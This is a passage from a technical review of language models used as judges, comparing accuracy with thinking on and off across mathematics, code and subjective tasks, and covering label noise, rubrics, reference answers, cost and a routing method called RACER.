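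More importantly, JudgeLRM-7B learned from examples of judging. Its results can't show whether habits that a model learned from solving problems carry over to judging. A later study tests this directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, took three chat models and trained two copies of each by reinforcement learning on the same collection of mathematics problems. One copy learned only to solve the problems, and the other learned only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. All the models then judged solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with these accuracies:

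| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to solve problems had almost no effect on the smallest model's judging, made the middle model's judging worse and improved the largest model's by 4.4 points. Training them to judge improved the judging of all three. It also taught them to solve problems about as well as training to solve did. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks differed by at most 1.5 points between the two kinds of training. Habits learned from judging seem to carry over to solving better than the other way around.

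Longer chains of thought did not by themselves make a model a better judge. The largest model, when trained to solve problems, used about 4,500 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for the copy trained to judge, yet it judged slightly worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which most of a model's apparent checks hardly affected its final answer, so a model may learn to write "wait" without learning to find errors.

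These results count against the idea that practice at solving problems automatically makes a model a good judge. They don't rule it out for much larger models such as o1 and R1. The largest model in the experiment did improve, and problem-solving habits may carry over to judging only with more capacity or training. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gains from turning on thinking in Qwen3 as evidence that problem-solving skills transfer to judging. That is reasonable, but the judge could also have scored higher because thinking helped it solve more of the problems.

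### Resisting fluent wrong answers

Chat models can be poor judges of mathematics partly because they respond to how an answer reads. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges pairs of solutions by different models. In pairs where exactly one solution was right, some judges' accuracy approached 100% when it came from the stronger model, but accuracy was often below 20% when it came from the weaker one. The researchers could also predict 70–75% of the verdicts from simple linguistic features, such as sequences of parts of speech.

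They conclude that judges favor better models even when those models are wrong, probably because of how they write. But questions that a weak model gets right and a strong model gets wrong are unusual, and the judge may make the strong model's mistake too. A judge that solved every problem itself could therefore show some of the same bias. Predicting a verdict from style also doesn't prove that style caused it, because style can reveal which model wrote the answer, and the better model is usually right.

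Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the wrong solutions that different models gave to the same problems. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' wrong solutions more often contained obvious faults, such as contradictions, arithmetic slips or a missing final answer.

In one example, two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2 or both choose an odd prime, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o's solution was consistent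 and well organized, but it omitted the case where both people choose 2 and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B marked this answer as correct, even though it had solved the problem when judging Llama-3.1-8B's response.

This is the best example of how a fluent answer can stop a judge from using what it can work out. It is less clear that thinking prevents this. With thinking on, the two Qwen3 judges also missed more errors when stronger models had written the solutions, although the charts suggest that their error detection declined more gently than that of chat models. Qwen2.5-72B still showed the pattern when it was told to solve the problem first. Strong models may therefore make mistakes that a judge is likely to repeat, as well as mistakes that it fails to notice.

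Jayarao and colleagues added misleading cues, such as a claim that most people preferred one response, and found that thinking made small Qwen3 judges about 6% more consistent on average. These cues differ from fluent writing, so the result supports the explanation only indirectly. On BiasBench, R1 chose the longer or more detailed wrong reply more often than V3 did, which is evidence against the explanation for open-ended replies. Thinking probably makes judges less swayed by fluent text when it gives them something firmer to rely on, such as a calculation.

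### Stronger models

Reasoning models judge checkable tasks better than chat models partly because they are better at solving them. Among the 15 models Zhou and colleagues tested, those that solved problems better were generally better judges, and the correlation between the two abilities was above 0.9 on mathematics problems of medium difficulty.

Thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics and code by 19 points with the same weights, so the gain cannot come from a difference in what the weights store. Reasoning models could still be better judges because they are stronger, if "stronger" means able to solve more problems, since the same model solves more when it thinks. But that explanation is nearly the same as saying that judges do better by solving the problem themselves, and it needs evidence that they use those solutions when judging.

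How well a model solves problems doesn't determine how well it judges answers. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about ten points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the better judge notices subtler errors. On one set of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged with about 70% accuracy. The models in this comparison had thinking turned off, so the results don't show how far turning it on would reduce these differences.

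### Explanations that can hold together

A judge can both solve a problem and check a given solution in one chain of thought, as in the example about 50!. The habits explanation is compatible with either, because it concerns where a skill came from, and a model that learned to backtrack could do so on its own solution or on someone else's. Resistance to fluent text may be a by-product of solving or checking, since a judge that has found its own answer or a false step has less reason to rely on style. General strength is a rival explanation only if the thinking itself does nothing, and comparisons with thinking on and off rule that out for the models tested.

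How much solving and checking each contribute probably depends on the task. The evidence for solving is strongest where each response ends in a short answer, since giving judges the correct answer brings almost all of them to about 95%. Solving can't explain how judges find errors in solutions with correct answers, and it isn't enough for judging code, so checking must contribute more in both cases. The claim that good judging comes from practice at solving problems has the weakest support, because the one direct test found no consistent effect.

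### An experiment to separate solving from checking

Most existing tests mix checking a solution with solving the problem, because a judge that can do the first can often do the second. A researcher could separate them by looking for problems that the judge cannot solve but whose faulty solutions contain a local error, such as a lost minus sign. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 attempts at each problem to measure how well each model could solve it. A researcher could do the same with thinking on and keep the problems that the judge never solves and a second group that it nearly always solves.

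The judge would then see three kinds of item, each with thinking on and off. Solving and checking predict gains from thinking on different items:

| What the judge sees | Gain if it only solves | Gain if it only checks steps |
|---|---|---|
| A problem it can solve, with two final answers and no working | yes | no |
| A problem it cannot solve, with a local error in the working | no | yes |
| A problem it can solve, with a false step but the right final answer | no | yes |

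The last two kinds need sound solutions mixed in, or a judge could score well by rejecting everything. The judge should also have to identify the false step, since it might otherwise reject a hard solution only because its own answer differs. The first kind should exclude problems whose answers can be checked by substitution, because a judge could get those right without solving them.

It would also be better to use natural errors than ones a model plants on request, which can look artificial. Reasoning models gained little on *PRMBench*, which uses planted errors. Experts would confirm that a reader can recognize each natural error from the surrounding lines. A second group of solutions could contain errors that no local check would find, such as a missing case. If thinking helped with the local errors but not with these, that would be strong evidence that the benefit comes from checking.

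A model that can't solve a problem alone may still be able to finish it after reading most of a correct solution, so "cannot solve" would have to mean "cannot solve even when given the earlier steps". The researcher could test this by giving the model the working up to the error and asking it to continue.

The result would matter for supervising models that solve problems their judges can't. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may not have to be as powerful as the model it checks. That is plausible if thinking helps a judge check answers to problems it can't solve, but much less plausible if thinking helps only by letting the judge solve the problem first.

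## Why reasoning adds less on subjective tasks

A judge that thinks through a mathematics problem can base its verdict on the answer it calculates or an error it finds in the working. When it judges helpfulness, safety or writing, thinking usually changes its accuracy by only a few points, and sometimes lowers it. Noisy labels may be hiding a real gain. These tasks may also give the judge nothing to derive, or it may lack knowledge of what readers prefer, which it can't acquire by thinking. Finally, thinking may change the standard the judge applies, which would explain the losses as well as the lack of gains.

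### Noisy labels

Suppose people truly prefer one reply in each pair, and the label names that reply with probability q. A judge with true accuracy a agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If the judge's errors are independent of the errors in the labels:

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + a(2q − 1)

The term (1 − q) is the same for every judge. If thinking raises true accuracy by g, measured accuracy therefore rises by g(2q − 1). A true gain of 15 points would look like this:

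| Probability that the label is right (q) | Measured gain |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 14.4 points |
| 0.75 | 7.5 points |
| 0.65 | 4.5 points |

We can estimate q from how often people agree, because two equally reliable annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The agreement rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench imply a q of about 0.78 and 0.75, so using a single vote per comparison from such datasets would hide nearly half of any gain. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, two readers of the same pair of stories agreed 53.8% of the time, which implies a q of about 0.64. At that q, a 15-point gain would be measured as about 4 points. Majority votes reduce this loss. With three annotators and a q of 0.75, the majority is right 84% of the time, and the measured part of a 15-point gain rises from 7.5 points to about 10.

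Noise of this kind can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss. Apart from sampling error, it also can't push a judge that is better than guessing below 50% accuracy, so o3's 42% on the Chinese pairs in *Beyond Correctness* needs another explanation.

Label noise is also a poor explanation for results on pairs that people agreed on. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested chat models on the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons with unanimous human votes. GPT-4o judged these pairs with and without first writing a brief explanation. Writing the explanation changed its accuracy by +0.4 points when it scored the replies separately, −0.5 when it scored them together and +1.4 when it named the better one. A small number of voters can agree by chance, but these labels should still be clean enough to reveal a large gain.

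Xiong and colleagues had the same judges compare replies on reasoning tasks and open-ended tasks, which allows a more direct check of the effect of noise. For a choice between two equally common options, agreement corrected for chance equals (2q − 1)², where q is the probability that a label is correct. Noise multiplies a true gain by the square root of that agreement. Their agreement was 0.81 on the reasoning tasks and 0.72 on the open-ended ones, which gives factors of 0.90 and 0.85. If o4-mini's true lead over GPT-4o were the same on both kinds of task, its measured lead would fall from 11.1 points on the reasoning tasks to about 10.5 on the open-ended ones, but it fell to 0.1.

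The derivation assumes independent errors. If annotators and a chat judge both favor longer replies, a judge that overcomes this bias by thinking will seem to get worse. Shared bias could explain some losses on ordinary votes, but not those on BiasBench, where the researchers agreed on every label and the longer reply was often wrong.

### Nothing to derive

Thinking helps most when a judge can work out an intermediate result and use it in the next step. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, between prompting for a chain of thought and asking for a direct answer. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation (such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

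They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain from writing out the steps came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. They also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan. Writing out the steps helped mainly with carrying out the plan, but a conventional solver program did that better than the models.

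A judge comparing two good poems has no equations to solve. It can write more about their imagery, but those comments can't be proved false the way a wrong sum can. They add a reason for the verdict but no new evidence. Chain of thought showed no benefit for essay scoring in two papers in the collection, but it showed a large benefit for rating dialogues in another, which used a private dataset. The studies used chat models from 2024 or earlier, so they support this explanation for reasoning models only by analogy.

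Reasoning helped little on questions about common sense and reading comprehension in these experiments, even though those questions have right answers. The benefit therefore seems to depend on whether a task has steps to work through, and subjective tasks often have few. Even on tasks with such steps, reasoning doesn't always help. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did worse at recognizing palindromes with thinking on, and Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with thinking on and off. Both models were already close to the maximum score on many of these tasks.

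Judgments about people can also require inference. *PerSo* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5 models on persuasion scenarios and found that thinking helped them identify emotions but lowered their accuracy on beliefs by 1.5 to 2.5 points at all three model sizes. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that people tend to state their beliefs openly, while readers must infer emotions from subtle cues. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking also helped with social intent, where the literal reading of a question is misleading, but hurt on some questions where the model's first intuition was right.

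More thinking can make such inferences worse. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The models failed more often when they thought for longer. Limiting their thinking reduced the problem, which suggests that the length caused some of the failures, although harder questions may also have made the models think for longer. The models often started from one of the supplied options and looked for a justification, and they did better when they had to reach an answer before matching it to the options. A judge comparing two replies could likewise start by favoring one and then look for reasons, which may be why R1 and QwQ-32B improved on BiasBench when they wrote an evaluation plan before seeing the replies.

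### Not knowing what readers prefer

A judge's careful reasoning about a reply may not reveal whether the user wants a brief answer. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) gives four examples of frontier models wrongly guessing what users were thinking. In one, GPT-5.4 had to predict why a user sent a follow-up message. The model took the word "it" to mean the switches the assistant had just explained, but the user was worried about licensing. The four examples are illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

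If missing knowledge is the problem, supplying it should help more than reasoning does. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness from 32 trained annotators and asked four models, including DeepSeek-R1, to predict a particular annotator's verdicts. Showing a model up to eight of that person's past judgments raised accuracy by as much as 9.9 points compared with showing none. The person's spoken explanations helped most, while records of clicks and reading time often made the predictions worse.

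Examples don't always work. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) found that when models judged emotion and morality, their reasoning stayed close to their prior assumptions despite the evidence in the prompt. The models tested are old by now, but the finding shows how a judge could write a long analysis that only restates its initial assumptions.

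This explanation accounts for low accuracy better than it accounts for thinking making accuracy worse. A judge that doesn't know what readers want should do equally badly with thinking on and off. Any explanation of why R1 does worse than V3 on some sets, or why reasoning models do worse than GPT-4o at judging creativity, has to include some harm from the thinking or the training behind it.

### Thinking changes the standard

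Psychologists have found something similar in people. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who did not. Wilson and Schooler suggest that when people look for reasons, they notice and choose by criteria that are not the best guide to quality. In a second study, some students choosing college courses rated every attribute of every course, which can make people distinguish less between the options.

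McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made people's judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. Reasoning judges show a similar pattern, but the human evidence is mixed. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found that having to justify a judgment only lowered people's confidence. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that preferences formed by analyzing reasons might be better informed, although they argue that people often choose well enough without that analysis.

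In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six tasks adapted from ones where thinking in words makes people perform worse. In one, the model saw 15 strings of letters built by hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first. On a smaller sample, o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. These questions have definite answers, so reasoning can reduce accuracy even when taste is not involved.

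Another of their tasks shows how reasoning can do harm. The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. Answering directly, GPT-4o learned all ten labels in 2.9 rounds on average. When it reasoned before each guess, it needed 12.5 rounds and often never learned them all. It settled at about eight correct labels out of ten, the same score as using the 80% feature alone, even though the feedback had already given it the right answers. In an easier version of the task, reasoning no longer hurt performance when a prompt told the model to match license plates.

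Scoring replies on a list of criteria could mislead a judge in the same way, but only when the criteria poorly match the real standard. When the label is a sum of features, counting those features should help.

Liu and colleagues' apartment task fits this prediction. Each model chose the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements, and the right answer was the apartment whose features had the highest average rating. Among the three models that reliably gave an answer, reasoning before answering raised accuracy in seven of nine comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points. People do badly on this task when they deliberate, probably because they can't remember all the features, but a language model can reread them.

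According to the Mind Hacks blog post *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), having to give reasons doesn't distort experts' judgments as it does novices', because experts' explicit reasons match their intuitions. By analogy, a judge that has learned what readers prefer might be able to reason about it without switching to the wrong criteria.

Thinking is not harmful in general, either. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off and found little evidence that thinking significantly lowered accuracy for most types of answer. It also found no significant correlation between the amount of thinking and the gain. The harm seems limited to particular tasks. Even in BiasBench, the best evidence of harm among judges, it comes mainly from two older reasoning models.

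### One correct verdict or a spread of opinion

All of this assumes that people share a true preference for one reply in each pair, but the story readers may not have. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%, and individual readers were consistent in which qualities they valued. Some of the apparent noise is therefore probably a real difference in taste.

If 60% of readers prefer one story, a judge that gives a single verdict can do no better than pick that story, but the verdict doesn't show that 40% of readers disagree. An alternative is to ask the judge to estimate what share of people would prefer each reply.

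*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this question on helpfulness, hate speech and emotion. The study compared R1 and smaller models trained on its output with chat models built on the same bases. On contested items, where between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer to the true split in only 18% of comparisons. The table shows how far the predictions were from the true share, in percentage points. The first three rows are averages over five model sizes, and the prompts contained no examples.

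| Predictor | Helpfulness | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 27.2 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 27.9 | 22.3 |
| Chat model, reasons first | 20.2 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 21.7 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning model | 24.0 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 24.6 |
| ModernBERT, a small model trained on human labels | 9.4 | 24.6 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 13.8 |

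Brief reasons helped the chat models on all five sets, so writing out reasons can't explain the reasoning models' weaker results. Ni and colleagues suspect that the cause is reasoning training, which rewards a single right answer. They read 40 items on which R1 and V3 made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 treated the written guideline as something everyone would apply in the same way, while V3 accounted for people's different backgrounds. This is the clearest sign that reasoning training changes the standard a model applies.

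None of the prompted models did well. Answering "half" for every contested item would give an error of at most 17 points, so these models mostly failed to detect that people were split. ModernBERT probably did well on the contested helpfulness items by staying near the middle, because on a random sample of that dataset, its predictions of where people would disagree had almost no correlation with where they did (0.003). On negative emotion, its correlation was 0.49, higher than any prompted model's, which is better evidence that training on human labels supplies missing knowledge.

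*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on classifying how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labeled each item. The researchers also gave models chains of thought written by other models. On one of the three datasets, the chain explained 99% of the variation in how often the top answer matched the majority's, but only 9% of the variation in how closely the predicted spread of answers matched the human spread. The choice of model reading the chain explained 83% of the variation in how closely the spreads matched.

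Thinking brought the predicted spread slightly closer to the human one in 19 of 21 comparisons. This is compatible with the results of Ni and colleagues, who compared models with different training. Training on single answers could make a model bad at predicting how opinions vary, and thinking might then correct only a little of the error.

Written reasons also narrow the spread of a judge's possible scores. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench replies separately on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its possible scores was 0.116 without reasons and 0.041 with them. Wang and colleagues used the average of the possible scores as the judge's score, and found that judges did better without reasons in 30 of 40 comparisons. But some of the comparisons in which judges did worse with reasons were on mathematics and code, so this narrowing can't by itself explain why subjective tasks gain less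 from reasoning.

The missing information may already be in the chain of thought. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a chain often contains reasons for each possible answer, and that researchers can use these reasons to explain why people choose differently. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) instead trains judges to match the distribution of human ratings. For contested items, the distribution is the better target because a single verdict doesn't show the disagreement. But measuring the distribution requires several labels per item, which many preference datasets don't have.

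### Could better tests or rubrics close the gap?

Some of the gap may come from poor tests, such as the helpfulness set with doubtful overall labels and the safety prompts that don't define "unsafe". The gains on mathematics may also be inflated. *OptimalThinkingBench* compares Qwen3 with the older Qwen2.5 and suggests that adding a thinking mode may have made the newer models worse at numeric questions when thinking is off.

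Written criteria have also helped some judges of safety and research reports. This suggests that many off-the-shelf judges probably do badly because they haven't been given the standard to apply.

But a rubric can close the gap only if thinking helps the judge more when it knows the standard than when it doesn't. RM-R1's lead over its answer-only version on RMB suggests that preference training may make this possible, but on creative writing, written criteria barely changed how much Qwen3-32B gained from thinking.

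## Choosing and setting up a judge for a given task

Whether thinking is worth paying for depends on the task, so anyone setting up a judge should test it with and without thinking on their own items. They can often predict the result by considering whether the verdict can be checked or is subjective.

### What would settle the verdict

If a program can check the answer, a judge is unnecessary. Otherwise, the question is whether a careful reader could work out the verdict from the material in the prompt and prove it to someone who disagreed.

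| What settles the verdict | Example | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation, proof or trace | Does this function return the right total? | Thinking on |
| A fact | Who appears in this video? | A source, or a judge that knows more |
| A written standard | Does this comment break the forum's rules? | The full rules in the prompt, with thinking on and off |
| A group's preferences | Which story would subscribers enjoy more? | Labeled examples from that group |

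Many tasks have both checkable and subjective parts. In a shop's reply to a complaint, the size of the refund is a calculation, whether the customer qualifies depends on the shop's policy, and the right tone depends on what customers like. It may be better to judge these separately and use thinking only for the refund calculation.

### Labeled items and a matched pair

The items should come from the real task, and the labels from people whose standard matters. Two people should label some of the same items, because their agreement suggests how well a judge could do. As described earlier, the test compares one model with thinking on and off, using the same prompt and showing each pair in both orders.

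A few hundred items per category will reveal a large gain but not a small one. If d is the share of items that only one setting gets right, g is the gain and n is the number of items, the approximate 95% margin on the gain is:

margin = 1.96 × √[(d − g²)/n]

Suppose turning thinking on raises a judge's accuracy by 5 points, and one setting is right and the other wrong on 20% of items. The margin of error on that gain is about 9 points with 100 items, 5 with 300 and 3 with 1,000.

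Sometimes judges score so similarly on such a test that the choice can rest on something other than accuracy. *PRBench* (2025) used 101 tasks to compare judges' verdicts with those of legal and financial experts on whether replies met certain criteria. The reasoning model o4-mini had an F1 score of 0.801 and the chat model GPT-4.1 had 0.802, close to the 0.813 found when comparing two experts with each other. The researchers chose o4-mini because it cost less. A reasoning judge can be cheaper than a chat model if its price per token is low and its reasoning is short.

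The test should also show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict, since this can differ even between similar tasks. Two 2025 papers used judges to grade research plans. In *Idea2Plan*, every judge was too lenient, wrongly passing more items than it wrongly failed, while in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the judges were stricter than the experts. If one error matters much more than the other, as in safety screening, the test should compare recall at a fixed false positive rate with thinking on, with it off and with the two scores averaged.

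### Comparing the gain with the cost

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with thinking on and off, using criteria that experts had written for reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The judge had to decide whether a report met one criterion, such as stating a particular financial risk. With thinking off, it answered only yes or no, so the gains from thinking are relative to a judge that wrote no reasoning.

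They also measured favoritism. Three models had written the reports, and for each model the researchers calculated how much more generous the judge was than the experts. The favoritism score is the gap between the most and least favored models, in percentage points. Each cell gives the result with thinking off and then on:

| Judge | Agreement with experts (F1) | Favoritism | Cost of the full test |
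|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3 → 78.4 | 2.9 → 0.3 | $1.87 → $7.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.4 → 77.5 | 3.1 → 2.8 | $0.62 → $2.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.2 → 74.0 | 5.0 → 3.1 | $20.06 → $62.64 |

Spending another $6 on Gemini 2.5 Flash improved agreement and almost removed the favoritism. Spending another $43 on Claude Sonnet 4 reduced favoritism but also lowered agreement.

More effort is not always better. The open model gpt-oss-120b did better at high effort on physics, chemistry and style, and better at low effort on finance. The style criteria include rules a judge can check, such as rounding prices to two decimal places, which makes the style result less surprising. Wang and colleagues used high effort for physics, chemistry and style, and low effort for everything else. This setup scored 78.2 on their overall measure, agreement minus favoritism, which matched Gemini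 2.5 Pro, and it cost $0.70 instead of $41.46. They seem to have chosen the split using the same items they scored it on, so 78.2 is probably slightly too high.

### Letting a router decide when to think

Zhang and colleagues automate the choice with RACER, a router that decides for each item whether the judge should think. They ran a judge on about 40,000 labeled pairs, both with and without thinking, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. They then trained a small neural network to predict from the text of the prompt and responses when thinking is worth the extra tokens. The aim is to get as many verdicts right as possible while keeping average token use within a budget.

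The mix of items may change after training, for example if a company that mostly judged chat starts judging code. RACER therefore considers every mix close to the training mix and plans for the worst:

choose the router π that maximizes [lowest accuracy(π, Q) over all Q], subject to [highest cost(π, Q) over all Q] ≤ C

Here C is the budget, and Q is any mix whose KL divergence from the training mix is at most a chosen limit. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A higher limit guards against larger changes in the mix. In practice, training gives extra weight to items that the router handles badly and to items that cost a lot.

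An example with invented numbers illustrates the savings from routing and the overhead of the guard. A company has 1,000 items to judge, 400 on mathematics and 600 on chat. Each verdict uses 1 unit with thinking off and 5 with it on, and the budget is 3,000 units. Thinking raises accuracy from 70% to 90% on mathematics and from 80% to 82% on chat. The budget is enough to judge 500 items with thinking on and the other 500 with it off.

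| Policy | Right verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never think | 760 | 1,000 |
| Think on 500 items chosen at random | 806 | 3,000 |
| Think on all the mathematics and 100 chat items | 842 | 3,000 |
| Always think | 852 | 5,000 |

Prioritizing mathematics items for thinking gets nearly all the benefit of thinking for 60% of the cost. But if the next batch has 700 mathematics items and 300 chat items, the same rule, which applies thinking to all the mathematics and a sixth of the chat, would cost 4,000 units. A cautious rule that applies thinking only to five-sevenths of the mathematics would stay within budget on that batch, but on the original batch the judge would get about 817 verdicts right instead of 842.

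The measured results below are averages over RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Costs in parentheses are multiples of the cost with thinking off. The budget was 4 for the Qwen3 judges and 3 for the Llama pair, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the version DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Judge | Never think | Always think | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% (1) | 78.4% (19.1) | 72.2% (3.6) |
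| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% (1) | 86.5% (6.3) | 85.8% (3.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% (1) | 87.9% (6.4) | 90.0% (3.9) |
| Llama pair | 67.3% (1) | 79.9% (4.1) | 80.9% (2.9) |

A router can be more accurate than constant thinking because thinking makes some correct verdicts wrong. However, the small leads here are not secure, since the paper reports RACER's accuracy for Qwen3-4B at a budget of 4 as 85.8% in one table and 86.7% in another, perhaps because the tables average the benchmarks differently. The savings are much clearer, except for the smallest judge, whose thinking uses so much of the budget that it can think on only about one item in seven.

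Zhang and colleagues switched off the budget guard for the benchmarks, so these results don't test it. In a separate test of the guard, they trained a router on safety items, where thinking cost 3.4 times as much as not thinking, and then used the router on items where the ratio was 4.7. The guarded router stayed within budget but was less accurate than the unguarded one, the same trade-off as in the invented example.

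Few people have 40,000 labeled pairs. With a few hundred, a rule for each category, like the one in *ProfBench*, is more realistic. Prompting the judge to decide whether it needs to think does not work, since the Qwen3 judges output "yes" more than 99% of the time.

### Supplying a reference answer

A judge can check an open-ended reply against a reference answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 open chat models on five sets of human-labeled pairs. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote most of the references.

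| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Improved prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Reference with little guidance on using it | 74.0% |
| Reference with detailed instructions | 79.1% |

Under the detailed instructions, the judge had to check facts against the reference and mark down anything that went beyond it. A reference therefore isn't very useful without instructions. GPT-4o itself also judged better with good references written by people.

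None of the 11 judges was a reasoning model, so the study doesn't show whether thinking would add to this gain or replace part of it. A reasoning judge could write its own reference, but that is risky. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that answering first improved a judge's verdicts on questions it answered correctly and worsened them on questions it got wrong.

A reference can count against good replies that take a different approach, and it may have no effect if it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges such references, and even strong judges often failed to follow them. This matters when the reference contains recent or private information, so the test items should include some answers that contradict the judge's training.

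### Writing a rubric

A rubric of yes-or-no items tells the judge what to look for. The best evidence that reasoning judges benefit comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 pairs. For each request, experts wrote between 2 and 10 items without seeing the replies. The judges worked with no rubric, with one they wrote themselves, or with the experts':

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
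|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (reasoning) | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (reasoning) | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (chat) | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |

The reasoning judges gained 25 to 33 points from the experts' rubrics but only 2 to 4 from rubrics they wrote themselves. The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers favored pairs that mislead judges, such as ones where the worse reply is much longer. They also didn't vary the thinking setting, so it's unclear whether thinking helps more once a judge has a good rubric.

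The judges' own rubrics often left out the most important requirement. One user asked what 120,000 in savings would come to after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded a reply that asked for the rate, but a model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so favored a reply that assumed 3%. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, accuracy stayed near 57% however many rubrics it sampled, while just two items from the experts' rubrics gave 75.4%.

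A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that rubrics written from the question alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on *JudgeBench* from 55.6% to 42.9%, while their refined rubrics raised it to 73.3%. To write the refined rubrics, a model looked at eight sample answers, split any item that more than two of them met, and removed items that overlapped or favored a weaker model's answers. Items that tended to agree also got less weight, so that no quality counted several times. Some of the gain may come from the sample answers. Half were by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that may have solved problems GPT-4o could not.

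Even with the experts' rubrics, judges in *RubricBench* were wrong at least about 15% of the time. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noticed that a reply lacked this but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Marking some items as mandatory and having a program calculate the verdict from the judge's answers should prevent this kind of mistake. But the program can't account for anything the rubric leaves out, and if both replies meet every item, the rubric gives no reason to prefer one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that yes-or-no items may miss differences of degree in tasks such as creative writing.

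Rubrics should be tested against people's verdicts, not only against other judges'. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the wording of existing rubrics without seeing human labels. Five judges then agreed with each other more often, but they agreed with people no more often than before.

### Judging one criterion at a time

When a judge answers the whole rubric in one reply, one item may influence the verdict on another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the verdict on an item can change with the other items in the prompt, even for the same response. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based judges, therefore uses a separate call for each criterion by default and lets users adjust the thinking setting.

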